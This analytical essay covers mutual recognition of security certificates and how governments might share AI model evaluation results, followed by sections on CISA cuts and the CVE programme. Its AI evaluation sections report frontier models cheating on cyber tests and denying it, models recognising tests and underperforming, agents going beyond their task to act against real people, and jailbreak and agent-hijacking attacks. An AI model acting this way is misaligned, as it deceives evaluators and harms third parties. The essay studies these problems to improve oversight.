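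The EUCC has two levels, "substantial" and "high". Under Regulation (EU) 2024/482, the level depends on how thoroughly the laboratory looked for vulnerabilities, which the Common Criteria grade from 1 to 5. Grades 1 and 2 count as substantial, and 3 to 5 as high. Private companies can also issue certificates if they are accredited and, for the high level, have government authorisation. ENISA's official list, *EU Cybersecurity Certificates*, had 112 certificates by summer 2026.

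The scheme took 57 months from the start of work to adoption, a long time for governments that already recognised one another's certificates and were using an established standard. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to complicated approval procedures and unclear responsibilities. The planned scheme for cloud services has fared worse because governments could not agree on whether data had to stay in Europe.

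### A German chip in France, Japan and the United States

Infineon, a German manufacturer, makes security chips for products such as passports and bank cards. One BSI certificate covers a family of these chips at EAL6, with an added requirement for handling flaws, and is valid until July 2030. The chips conform to a protection profile, but not to one of the collaborative profiles that the CCRA recognises in full.

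| Buyer | What it accepts | What may need further testing |
|---|---|---|
| France | The full EAL6 result | Whatever another company adds to the chip |
| Japan | The result as if it were EAL2 | Anything above EAL2 that the buyer requires |
| United States, ordinary use | The same as Japan | The same as Japan |
| United States, national security systems | The EAL6 result is not enough | Conformance to a US-approved profile, if one covers the product |

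France accepts the full result because security chips belong to one of the SOG-IS technical domains. If a French company adds passport software to the chip, a laboratory can examine the software and how it works with the chip without testing the chip again. Evaluators call this a composite evaluation. It saves a lot of work because many different cards use the same chip.

Japan has to recognise the certificate only up to EAL2. A Japanese bank that wants stronger assurance can read the published German report and decide to trust it, since EAL2 is only the minimum that Japan must recognise. But if the bank's own rules require a higher level from a certificate that Japan formally recognises, the bank needs more testing. The limit is easy to miss in publicity for such chips. Electropages' *First Common Criteria Certification for post-quantum cryptography algorithm on a security controller* (2025)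 described another Infineon chip at EAL6 and noted that governments "around the globe" recognise the standard, though most of them do not recognise certificates at that level.

The United States has the same duty as Japan, but its own scheme no longer uses EALs. The NSA runs that scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which requires each product to match an approved profile exactly. National security systems generally have to use products that meet those profiles. *US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025) also lists a separate NSA programme for commercial products that protect classified information. An EAL6 certificate does not by itself satisfy an American profile, because the German laboratory may have tested different claims.

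The extra testing can happen outside America. atsec reports that 52 of the products it evaluated under the Swedish, German and Italian schemes were added to NIAP's list of approved products. These buyers seem to care more about whether the laboratory used the right profile than about which country it was in.

### Labels for consumer devices

Recognition also works for cheaper tests of simpler products. In 2020, Singapore introduced a four-level cyber security label for consumer devices. The lowest level covers basics such as not shipping every camera with the same password, and the highest requires a laboratory to try to break into the device.

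Singapore made its first recognition agreements with Finland and Germany, and added South Korea in 2024. Japan became the fifth partner country in March 2026 (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *Singapore Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with Japan on Mutual Recognition*, 2026), and that agreement took effect on 1 June (Digital Watch, *Singapore and Japan launch mutual recognition of IoT cybersecurity labels*).

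Under Singapore's agreement with Britain, in force since January 2026, Britain treats any device with Singapore's label as compliant with its law on minimum security requirements for consumer devices. A device that complies with the British law gets only a simplified application for Singapore's lowest label, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs MoU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition*. This difference seems sensible, since a device that meets the legal minimum may not meet the requirements for a higher label.

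Bilateral agreements become hard to manage as more countries join, because eleven countries would need 55 of them to connect every pair. In October 2025, the eleven members of the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative (2025) held their first meeting and said they wanted to promote "harmonised security requirements". The initiative is a forum for cooperation, and manufacturers still seem to depend on the bilateral agreements for recognition.

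### Whether certified products have fewer flaws

A Common Criteria evaluation usually takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) tried to find out what buyers get for this. They collected the public records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and wrote software to match each product with known vulnerabilities in the US National Vulnerability Database.

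The researchers found at least one listed vulnerability for 362 products, or about 7%. The true share is probably higher, because the software could match only 13% of certificates to any product in the database, partly because some products are not in it, and the smart card industry rarely reports flaws there. When the researchers checked a sample of the matches by hand, 89% were correct.

About 41% of the vulnerabilities were already public when the product received its certificate. Some may not have affected the exact configuration the laboratory tested, but the figure is still concerning because searching for known flaws is one of the laboratory's basic tasks.

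Janovsky and colleagues then left out smart cards and checked whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or less severe flaws. They used a correlation from −1 to 1, where a negative number means that higher levels go with fewer or milder flaws. The correlation was −0.02 for the number of flaws, which is practically zero. For average severity it was −0.28, or −0.34 when they looked only at how thoroughly the laboratory had searched for vulnerabilities. The severity result is modestly encouraging, but it doesn't show that evaluation made the flaws milder, because products at different levels also differ in kind, and researchers look harder for flaws in popular ones.

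The study did not compare certified products with uncertified ones of the same type, age and popularity, so it cannot show whether certification makes a product safer. For now, the evidence better supports paying for a careful search for vulnerabilities than paying for a higher overall certification level.

A flaw in Infineon's chips shows what can go wrong when many countries rely on the same certified part. In 2017, researchers discovered that the chips generated some encryption keys in a way that let attackers work out the private key. Estonia's national identity cards used affected chips, which had a French certificate. An Austrian company's warning went to all EU members on 20 June, but it named two card products from another company and did not mention the chip's manufacturer. The Estonian government did not learn that its cards were affected until early September, shortly before local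 elections in which people could use the cards to vote online.

Janovsky and colleagues tested whether public certificates could have helped. They traced the two products in the warning to the certificates of their underlying chips, then found more than a hundred other certificates that referred to those chips. The certificate for Estonia's cards was not among them, because the cards used a different certified chip with the same faulty software library. A public list of each product's components would have made the connection easier to find.

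### When a certified product changes

When a manufacturer fixes a flaw in a certified product, the laboratory has not tested the new version. A government agency can either install the uncertified fix or keep the certified version with its known flaw. *SoK* treats this as a weakness of the whole approach, and the problem would be worse for an AI model that its developer changes every few weeks.

For a small change, the manufacturer describes the change and its effect on security, and the national body can extend the certificate under the schemes without a full evaluation. Larger changes need further testing. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) warns that manufacturers may put off security improvements to avoid the trouble.

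Janovsky and colleagues read 25 of these updates, all for products found to have a flaw after certification. One manufacturer fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all three had been public beforehand. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the instructions so that users would keep it switched off. Several manufacturers argued that a flaw lay outside the boundary in the security target, but readers could not check this because the schemes do not publish the manufacturers' analyses.

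Expiry dates limit how old a certificate can get. The Common Criteria Portal normally archives certificates after five years, though American ones can expire sooner. Sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a public database, lists an archive date two years later for a Juniper network switch certified in the United States on 1 June 2026, and five years later for a French identity card application certified the same day. Both periods are long compared with the time attackers need to exploit a new flaw. More practically, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security publishes bulletins about newly discovered flaws on its *Common Criteria* page, including one in October 2026 about Citrix products that many organisations use for remote access.

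### Whether certificates measure paperwork

Critics have long complained that Common Criteria evaluations reward documentation more than security. Securosis argued in 2008 that a certificate mostly confirms that a product's features match their documentation. A manufacturer can also make the evaluation easier by leaving difficult features out of its scope. The certified configuration may be so restrictive that few customers use it, and Patel notes that some administrators never discover the separate guide to setting it up.

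The schemes have a fair answer to part of this. NATO argues that evaluators learn how a product works from the inside, which gives more confidence than attacking it from the outside. Evaluators also test the product. If a company claims its device supports twelve encryption methods and the evaluator finds nine, or if the device accepts a broken digital certificate, the product does not match its documents and somebody has to fix one or the other. Canada's scheme recommends certified products because accredited laboratories have checked the claims made about them, but it states that a certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

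Manufacturers pay the laboratories that evaluate their products, and *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) points out that this gives them a reason to choose a laboratory that asks few questions. National bodies can withdraw a laboratory's licence, but the researchers knew of no case in which one had. Strict laboratories complained to the researchers about losing business.

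Their best-known example is a payment terminal that criminals could tap by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside. The terminal had no proper certificate, although people often cite it as a certified product that failed. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it for a British banking body, but no national certification body had reviewed the work, and the researchers could not find out which laboratory it was. The case is therefore better evidence for the government's review than against it. However, GCHQ, which ran the British scheme, seemed uninterested in stopping manufacturers from calling such products certified.

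Shared profiles help with the paperwork problem because the manufacturer no longer writes its own claims. They do little about a laboratory's incentive to please its customer, especially when the laboratory decides how hard to look for unknown flaws. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should perhaps not be free to choose the laboratory when other people have to rely on the result. A national body could assign the laboratory and still bill the manufacturer.

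## Accepting another country's AI evaluation

France can rely on a German certificate for a security chip because both countries know which chip the laboratory tested, which claims it checked and what method it used. A government would need similar information to rely on a foreign AI evaluation. Suppose Canada is deciding whether its departments may use a new American model, and the British institute has already tested how well the model can break into company networks. Canada's institute could repeat the test, but it would need several weeks and the developer's consent.

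To use the British result instead, Canada would need five things:

1. A fixed object, so that the ministries get the model Britain tested
2. An agreed requirement for the model to meet
3. A method that gives roughly the same result when someone else repeats it
4. A competent tester
5. A rule for what happens when the model changes

Security certificates provide all of these, at least on paper. AI evaluations provide some of them in part.

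### The model and the requirement

A developer can identify a model quite precisely. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, they gave the dated identifier under which customers could use it. They also warned that an updated version might give different results.

It is harder to say whether the safeguards are part of the model. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the institutes switched off the safeguards on American models to measure their full capabilities. A Canadian ministry would use the public version, which has safeguards, while a thief who stole the weights would have something closer to what the institutes tested. Canada can be reasonably sure that the tested model is the one it would use if the British report gives the exact version and the state of the safeguards, and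 the developer confirms that it is selling the same thing.

There is hardly any agreed requirement for models to meet. The 2024 testers told readers not to treat their results as a sign that the model was safe or ready for release, so there was no verdict for another country to accept. The White House has written a framework for vetting frontier models, but Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. A foreign government can't sensibly accept a pass without knowing what a model must do to pass. Even some American companies that work with open-weight models did not know whether they could submit them, according to Fortune (2026).

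The EU has gone furthest in specifying what makes a good test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal validity (the result reflects the model rather than a fault in the test) and external validity (the result holds outside the laboratory). These requirements apply only to the test, and a model could still do alarmingly well on a test that met all of them.

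### Two institutes, 200 tasks

Suppose the Canadian and Japanese institutes each give the same model the same 200 hacking tasks. The model solves 60 (30%) in Canada and 84 (42%) in Japan.

Chance alone would produce some difference. The standard error measures how far a result typically strays because of chance. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*):

- Canada: √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 3.2 percentage points
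- Japan: √(0.42 × 0.58 / 200) = 3.5 points
- The difference between them: √(3.24² + 3.49²) = 4.8 points

The 12-point gap is therefore 2.5 times its standard error. If the two tests were equivalent, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 85 comparisons. The institutes should look for a cause other than chance, although they cannot be sure how large its effect is, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 21 points.

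This calculation treats the two sets of tasks as separate samples. Because the tasks were the same, the institutes can learn more by comparing the results task by task. Suppose the model solved 50 tasks in both countries, 10 only in Canada and 34 only in Japan. The standard error of the difference then falls to 3.2 points, which makes chance a much less likely explanation. The institutes can also look for a cause in the 34 tasks solved only in Japan. If most of them involved taking a program apart, for example, Japan may have supplied a better tool for that.

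Several differences in set-up could explain the gap:

| Difference | How it could produce the gap | What both reports must state |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Japan tested a newer version, or one without safeguards | Exact version, date and state of safeguards |
| Attempts | Japan gave the model several tries at each task | Number of tries and how the institute counted them |
| Budget | Japan let the model work for longer | Limits on tokens, steps and time, and how often the model reached them |
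| Tools | Japan gave the model internet access or extra software | Every tool and network permission |
| Elicitation | Japan's staff spent longer improving the prompts | Final prompts, practice tasks and staff time |
| Grading | Japan accepted answers that Canada would have rejected | Scoring rules, human checks and any cheating found |
| Faults | Some of Canada's test machines did not work | Which tasks were faulty and whether they counted |
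| Test recognition | The model noticed the test in Canada and held back | Signs of recognition in the logs, and how staff looked for them |

The number of attempts allowed could account for the whole gap between the two countries' scores. If Canada allowed one attempt per task and Japan allowed two, counting the task as solved if either succeeded, a model that scored 30% in Canada could score up to 51% in Japan (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). The real gain would normally be smaller, because some tasks are too hard for the model however often it tries.

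Token limits matter most in long tasks, because a model that ran out of tokens halfway would look weaker than it is. Doubling the limit made almost no difference in the Network's 2025 hacking exercise, which used separate challenges. But the British and American institutes also use a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and they allow 100 million tokens for it.

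Giving a model tools can reverse an evaluation's conclusion. In 2024 the American institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The model did significantly worse than human experts without tools and better than them with tools. A foreign health ministry that saw only one of those results would have been misled about how the model compared with experts.

Elicitation effort is the hardest difference to remove, because even if two institutes agree on a time limit for it, one may have more skilled staff. The 2024 testers had tuned their set-up for Claude and acknowledged that this could create arbitrary differences between Claude and the other models. If Canada and Japan exchanged prompts and each reran the test with the other's, they would find out how much of the gap between their results came from elicitation.

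### Models that cheat or recognise a test

Unlike firewalls, AI models sometimes cheat to score well when tested. In 2026, the British institute found that all five frontier models it checked had cheated on cyber tasks. Most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*), so asking a model whether it cheated is no substitute for reading the logs. If Japan's institute counted answers obtained by cheating as successes and Canada's excluded them, Japan's would report a higher score for the same model.

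A model that recognises a test might refuse a harmful request that it would accept from a customer, or deliberately do badly at a task that would reveal a dangerous ability. If Canada and Japan both tested such a model, they could get the same reassuring result and both be wrong. Repeating a test protects against careless testing but does little to detect this behaviour.

Volkswagen exploited the same weakness with its diesel cars. Their software detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test ran. Approval by one EU country was enough to sell a car in all of them, so every country relied on results that did not reflect normal driving. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road.

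AI testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary use and compare the results with the model's behaviour after release. They can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, though a model may detect a test without mentioning it. An institute that finds no such remarks should therefore describe how it searched, and avoid claiming that the model did not detect the test.

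### A competent tester

AI institutes have no equivalent to the shadow certification that the Common Criteria require of a new national body. They can judge one another by reputation, published methods and experience of working together, all of which favour Britain. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and notes that safety organisations around the world have adopted its tools.

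Testing well also means keeping the model under control. In August 2026 the British institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It had given the agents internet access to match what an attacker would have. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then worked with the NCSC's help to tighten control of internet access, monitor tests as they ran and reconsider their design. By 1 October it could resume most of the work.

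A partner could reasonably trust the institute more for publishing the incident, which the partner might otherwise never have learned about. But the changes may also have affected the scores, because an agent with less internet access may solve fewer tasks. Canada should therefore not assume that British results from July and October are comparable.

Canada could copy shadow certification by sending two or three staff to observe a British evaluation. They would watch the British testers tune prompts and read a sample of the logs themselves, then decide whether the conclusion was fair. This would also show whether the testers had been too lenient with the developer. The British institute might be tempted to be lenient because it depends on developers' goodwill, much as a security laboratory depends on manufacturers' fees.

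### When the model changes

There seems to be no agreed way to extend an AI test result after a small change, as the Common Criteria allow for certificates.

A workable rule for retesting would depend on what changed. New weights would need a fresh test. New tools or a larger budget could let the same weights do more, so the tester would repeat the affected tasks. A new filter would need only a test of the safeguards, and a price change would need no retesting. The developer would have to promise to report each change, because Canada might not notice it.

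Spot checks would be of limited help because they would detect only large changes. If Canada reran 20 of the 200 tasks every month on a model with a 42% success rate, the standard error would be about 11 percentage points.

Results also go out of date when a model's weights stay the same. US AISI and UK AISI had access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited period, and expected users to find better ways to prompt it and get past its safeguards. Results therefore need an expiry date, probably within months, whereas a security certificate can last five years.

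### What Britain and America have tested together

The British and American institutes have the most experience of joint testing, beginning with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Their report on Claude covered four subjects, and each institute ran its own tests on each of them:

| Subject | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about practical research | Did not publish its findings |
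| Hacking | Cybench, a public set of challenges | Public and private tasks, including finding flaws and attacking networks |
| Software and AI development | MLAgentBench, a public set of machine learning tasks | Its own choice of tasks for AI agents |
| Safeguards | HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests | Known jailbreaks and attacks on agents |

The institutes helped each other with methods and interpretation. Both tried their tests on practice tasks, fixed the problems they found and then ran the full set. They gave Anthropic their first findings before the release. Because they mostly used different tasks, together they tested more than either could have alone, but the exercise gave little evidence of whether they would get the same score on the same test.

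In 2025 they worked more on safeguards. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both institutes tested several versions of the system it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. With OpenAI, they mostly worked on different problems. In July, CAISI helped OpenAI look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user. CyberScoop described an attack that let researchers take over another user's agent half the time. From May to August, the British institute tested whether people could get help with biological weapons from OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave it unreleased safeguards and models that had no safeguards.

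The two institutes also worked with Gray Swan, a security company, and several AI developers on a paper about a public competition to attack AI agents. CAISI summarises the paper in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain, the two governments promised to work towards best practices for measuring AI models, but they did not promise to accept each other's results.

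The institutes came closest to a shared result with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. They published a joint assessment a week later, before the planned public release of the model's weights. The ExploitBench test has 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In the simulated 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5.

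The eight-point gap between the two Chinese models on ExploitBench might be chance, because with only 41 tasks the standard error of the difference could be as high as 10 points. The network attack is better evidence that Kimi K3 is stronger. Kimi K3 completed that attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, another institute that stopped after five attempts would see no success 59% of the time.

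In their assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI give one set of results under both names and do not say which institute ran which test, so outsiders cannot tell whether either checked the other's work. The assessment also falls short of a joint advisory because it contains no advice for companies that might host the model or have to defend against it.

### The audits American companies have promised

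Private auditors may soon produce another kind of evidence. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a board committee oversees everyone involved. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

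On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards in place, so an auditor could start a month before there are standards to audit against.

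It is also unclear what the auditors will examine. Under the accord, they assess whether a company's controls work. In the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said their job was "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves. Canada's ministries would want to know both whether a model could break into a hospital's systems and whether the company would notice, but an auditor might confirm only that the company would notice.

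An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law of its kind.

It is unclear whether any foreign government has said it will accept the accord's audits or the Illinois audits. The accord's auditors have barely started, if their companies have hired them at all, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. A government could accept the reports without a treaty by recognizing them in its own rules. It should first ask to see the standard, the auditor's qualifications and at least one full report, and find out who chose the auditor. The EU could use a good audit as evidence that a company follows its own safety procedures, but would still need evaluations that met the Code's requirements.

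### Three ways to rely on a foreign test

Full recognition would save the most work. If Britain decided that a model met an agreed limit on hacking ability, Canada would accept that decision, and the developer could show its unreleased model to fewer people. CSIS warned in 2024 that proving a product safe by ten measures in ten jurisdictions could be prohibitively expensive. Scale AI, which sells model testing, has suggested that developers could test a model once and share the results with institutes around the world. But countries have not agreed on the limit, and those that accepted an institute's decisions would also accept its mistakes, as happened with Volkswagen's cars.

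A government could instead recognise another country's methods and testers but not its verdicts. Canada would treat Britain's 42% as if its own institute had measured it, then decide whether 42% was too high for a ministry, a hospital or the public. CSIS has described a similar arrangement, in which countries use the same measurements but set different thresholds, as they do for cars and aircraft. This suits governments that disagree about risk, but the score also depends on judgment, especially about elicitation. A list of approved methods could reduce that problem, but it might also leave institutes using outdated tests on new models.

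The cautious choice is to share raw results and let each country judge them. Britain, for example, would send Canada the logs, prompts and outcome of every task. Canada could then look for cheating, correct lenient grading and apply its own law to what the model said. This arrangement requires the least trust in British judgment, but Britain must trust Canada more than under any other arrangement to protect the logs, which may contain working attacks and the developer's secrets. Reviewing the results also requires skilled staff, which smaller institutes may not have, and the logs cannot show how the model would have responded to prompts that nobody tried.

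It seems best for two or three institutes that already share secrets to start by exchanging raw results. If they repeatedly reached the same conclusions on one kind of test, they could begin to recognise each other's scores for that kind of test alone, as European countries did with smart cards. Full recognition should wait until governments have agreed on what a model must not be able to do.

AI safety institutes can treat another country's finding of danger differently from a reassuring one. If British testers get a model to break into a realistic network, they have shown that it can, even if Canadian testers failed. A failed British attempt is weaker evidence, because the model may be incapable or the testers may have used poor prompts or too small a budget. Canada could therefore act on a British finding of danger as soon as someone had checked the logs for cheating and grading errors,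 and give a reassuring finding a short expiry date.

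## Keeping cooperation going when a member cuts back or withholds

Canada can act on a British finding only if Britain still has people to run the tests and is willing to send the results. Since 2025, cyber agencies have had trouble with both staffing and willingness to share. Most of the trouble involves the United States, the member the others rely on most.

### CISA after the cuts

CISA has lost a third of its staff since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026). Hundreds left in the first months, and the administration dismissed others during a government shutdown that October. Tricia McLaughlin, a Homeland Security official, defended the October layoffs by saying CISA had previously focused on "censorship, branding and electioneering", according to *Trump's Shutdown Layoffs Hit Homeland's Cybersecurity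 Agency* (Bloomberg Government, 2025).

The official figures are easy to misread, because some count funded positions and others count people.

| What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Funded positions, spring 2025 | about 3,732 |
| Positions the administration requested for fiscal year 2026 | 2,649 |
| Employees, February 2026 | 2,341 |
| Employees due to keep working if funding lapsed | 888 |
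| Positions the administration requested for fiscal year 2027 | 2,865 |

Federal News Network (2025) took the first two figures from CISA's budget documents. The February figures come from written testimony by Gottumukkala (2026), then CISA's acting director. For 2027, AFCEA cites a budget justification in which CISA describes the change as a cut of 867 positions. That cut is again measured from 3,732 positions, so the reduction requested for 2026 apparently never took effect, although people left anyway. The 2027 request would leave CISA with 524 more positions than it had employees in February, so much of the proposed cut would remove jobs that are already empty.

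Which offices close matters more to foreign partners. CISA's 2027 budget request would eliminate the "international affairs external engagement offices" in the division that handles partnerships, MeriTalk reports. CISA says it wants to concentrate on coordinating the protection of critical infrastructure. A Dutch analyst who already knows an American analyst could still call, but CISA might have no one whose job is to introduce analysts who haven't met. Congress had not settled the agency's 2027 budget by early December.

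The Department of Homeland Security shut down from 14 February to 30 April 2026 because its funding lapsed, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*. Three days before the lapse, Gottumukkala told Congress that 38% of CISA's employees would keep working, and only on tasks essential to protecting life and property.

CISA has also gone almost two years without a director confirmed by the Senate. Trump's first nominee withdrew after months of waiting, and Nick Andersen has run the agency in an acting capacity since February. In November, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data company Palantir, who promised senators an analysis of the gaps the cuts had left. But DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* that one Democratic and one Republican senator planned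 to hold up the nomination. DiMolfetta (2026) also reported, in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, that the official in charge of CISA's response to software flaws was leaving that autumn.

CISA is now trying to rebuild. Andersen said in September that about 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). It is harder to say what CISA can no longer do. House Democrats asked Congress's watchdog in August to find out (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*), but the watchdog does not seem to have published an answer yet.

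### Whether the joint advisories suffered

Allied agencies continued to publish joint advisories in 2026, including during the lapse. The April advisory on Chinese covert networks and the guidance on AI agents both came out no later than the day the department reopened. Britain led the first and Australia probably led the second. The NSA, which belongs to the Department of Defense, announced both in the United States, so American participation did not depend only on CISA's budget. Having two agencies in different departments helped protect against a funding lapse in one of them, though nobody designed the arrangement for that purpose.

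There seems to be no count showing whether the number of advisories fell. By the count that Canbaz and colleagues used, CISA issued fourteen joint advisories between November 2024 and August 2025. A fair comparison would apply the same counting rules to 2026. It would also need to separate threat advisories from guidance, since a depleted agency might keep its total up by writing more guidance, which is easier to produce.

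Leadership of the joint guides may have shifted somewhat away from CISA. Of the main 2026 documents, CISA led only the July guide on vulnerability disclosure. *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (Jamison, 2026) lists the NSA and partners from Japan, Britain and the Netherlands on that guide. But Britain, Canada and Australia were already leading guides on edge devices in early 2025, before most of the cuts, so CISA's decline cannot be the only reason for the shift.

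The advisories' content does not look weaker, and the July one on routers was full of technical detail. The cuts may have damaged work that is harder to see from outside, such as phoning a hospital about an intruder it has not noticed, or checking whether anyone followed last year's advice.

### A numbering system with one sponsor

CISA lost staff over months, but updates to the CVE list, which gives each software flaw a shared number, nearly stopped in a day. In April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract to run the list was about to expire. It told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the website would stay online but that no new flaws would be added after 16 April.

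Losing the ability to add entries would have been worse than losing the website. Anyone can keep a copy of the public records, but newly discovered flaws would no longer get a shared number. A Finnish company and an American one might then give the same flaw different names, and a hospital that received both warnings would have to work out whether they referred to the same problem.

CISA extended the contract at the last minute by eleven months, to 16 March 2026. The Record put the contract's value at $57.8 million. Service continued without a gap, but other governments saw that they relied on a contract they could neither see nor renew. RSIS's *The CVE Funding Crisis* (2025), written in Singapore, treats this reliance as a danger for all of Southeast Asia.

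CISA and MITRE have since agreed on a new contract. In January 2026, the programme's board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to minutes later made public. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) also reports that the programme now has a protected line in CISA's budget, but that claim rests on unnamed sources and on board member Pete Allor's understanding of what changed. MITRE has refused to show the contract to the board member who repeatedly asked for it, so the programme's advisers cannot check how long the money will last.

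Governance has changed less than funding. In September 2025, CISA published a plan that called for "global participation" in running the programme. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* says the agency was also considering other sources of money. Andersen told MeriTalk that foreign partners should feel they had a say, or the system might split. But the 24-member board still mostly gives advice, MITRE makes the final decisions, and CISA remains the sponsor.

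In September 2026, CISA followed up with a white paper on the quality of the records. An official said the agency would keep leading the programme "into the foreseeable future". Experts quoted in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) mostly liked the aims but doubted the details. Tom Alrich, who works on product identifiers, complained that a growing share of new records do not identify the affected software in machine-readable form. This gap matters more as the list grows. AI tools are helping people find flaws faster, and *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 new entries for the year.

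Congress has considered putting CISA's role into law. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a proposed addition to the annual defence bill. In August, officials warned that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A law would make it harder for an official to let the contract expire by accident, but it would also tie the list more closely to one government, which worries the Europeans.

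### The databases set up as alternatives

Several alternatives to CVE appeared within weeks of the scare, and they protect against different failures.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs a European vulnerability database. The database has its own identifiers, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* points out that it is built on CVE numbers. If CVE stopped, European copies of old records would therefore remain available, but new records would become patchy. ENISA also takes part in the CVE programme and says it remains committed to it. CSO Online reports early discussions about amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an ENISA identifier instead of a CVE number.

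Luxembourg's computer incident response centre launched a more independent system, which The Stack describes as decentralised. Each participating organisation receives a prefix and can number flaws without asking a central office. No single funder can stop this system, but two organisations can give the same flaw different numbers, and somebody has to match the entries.

Members of the CVE board set up the non-profit CVE Foundation to explore taking over the existing list. Allor, one of its founders, became less keen to replace the CVE programme once the programme's funding looked secure. He told CSO Online that he saw no reason to fight the programme when he could use it. As a simpler precaution, the security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers to hand out during an interruption.

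CISA opposes handing the list to anyone else, arguing that private organisations have conflicts of interest and might put shareholders ahead of national security. That objection is fair for a company, but not for a non-profit or a body that several governments run together.

### The law that protects companies that share

The United States has also repeatedly let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lapse. This 2015 law protects companies when they share signs of an attack. It first expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since revived it for short periods, and it has lapsed a handful of times in two years, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026).

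The main obstacle to a long renewal of the information-sharing law is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible and insists that any such renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The Trump administration wants a renewal of several years, and business groups have asked Congress for ten, as Starks reported in November in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026). The current extension expires on 11 December 2026. A House bill introduced on 8 December would extend the law again as part of a package that funds the government until 19 March. A longer renewal may become easier in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Paul gives up the chair.

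When the law lapses, companies can still legally share information, but doing so is riskier. An American power company that finds traces of a Chinese intruder may ask its lawyers before telling anyone, and a warning that used to take an hour may take a week. This would affect allies indirectly, because joint advisories often start with what American companies notice. The harm is plausible, but there seem to be no public figures on how much less companies shared during the lapses.

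### Intelligence that governments held back

Budget documents can show that a member is short of staff, but withholding is much harder to establish because a government that isn't sent a warning usually doesn't know it existed. Some public reports of withholding since 2025 are much better documented than others.

| What reportedly happened | Basis | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| The US paused intelligence for Ukraine, March 2025 | The CIA director confirmed it publicly | The US resumed sharing about a week later |
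| The US defence secretary told Cyber Command to stop planning against Russia, early 2025 | Unnamed officials | The Pentagon denied any stand-down |
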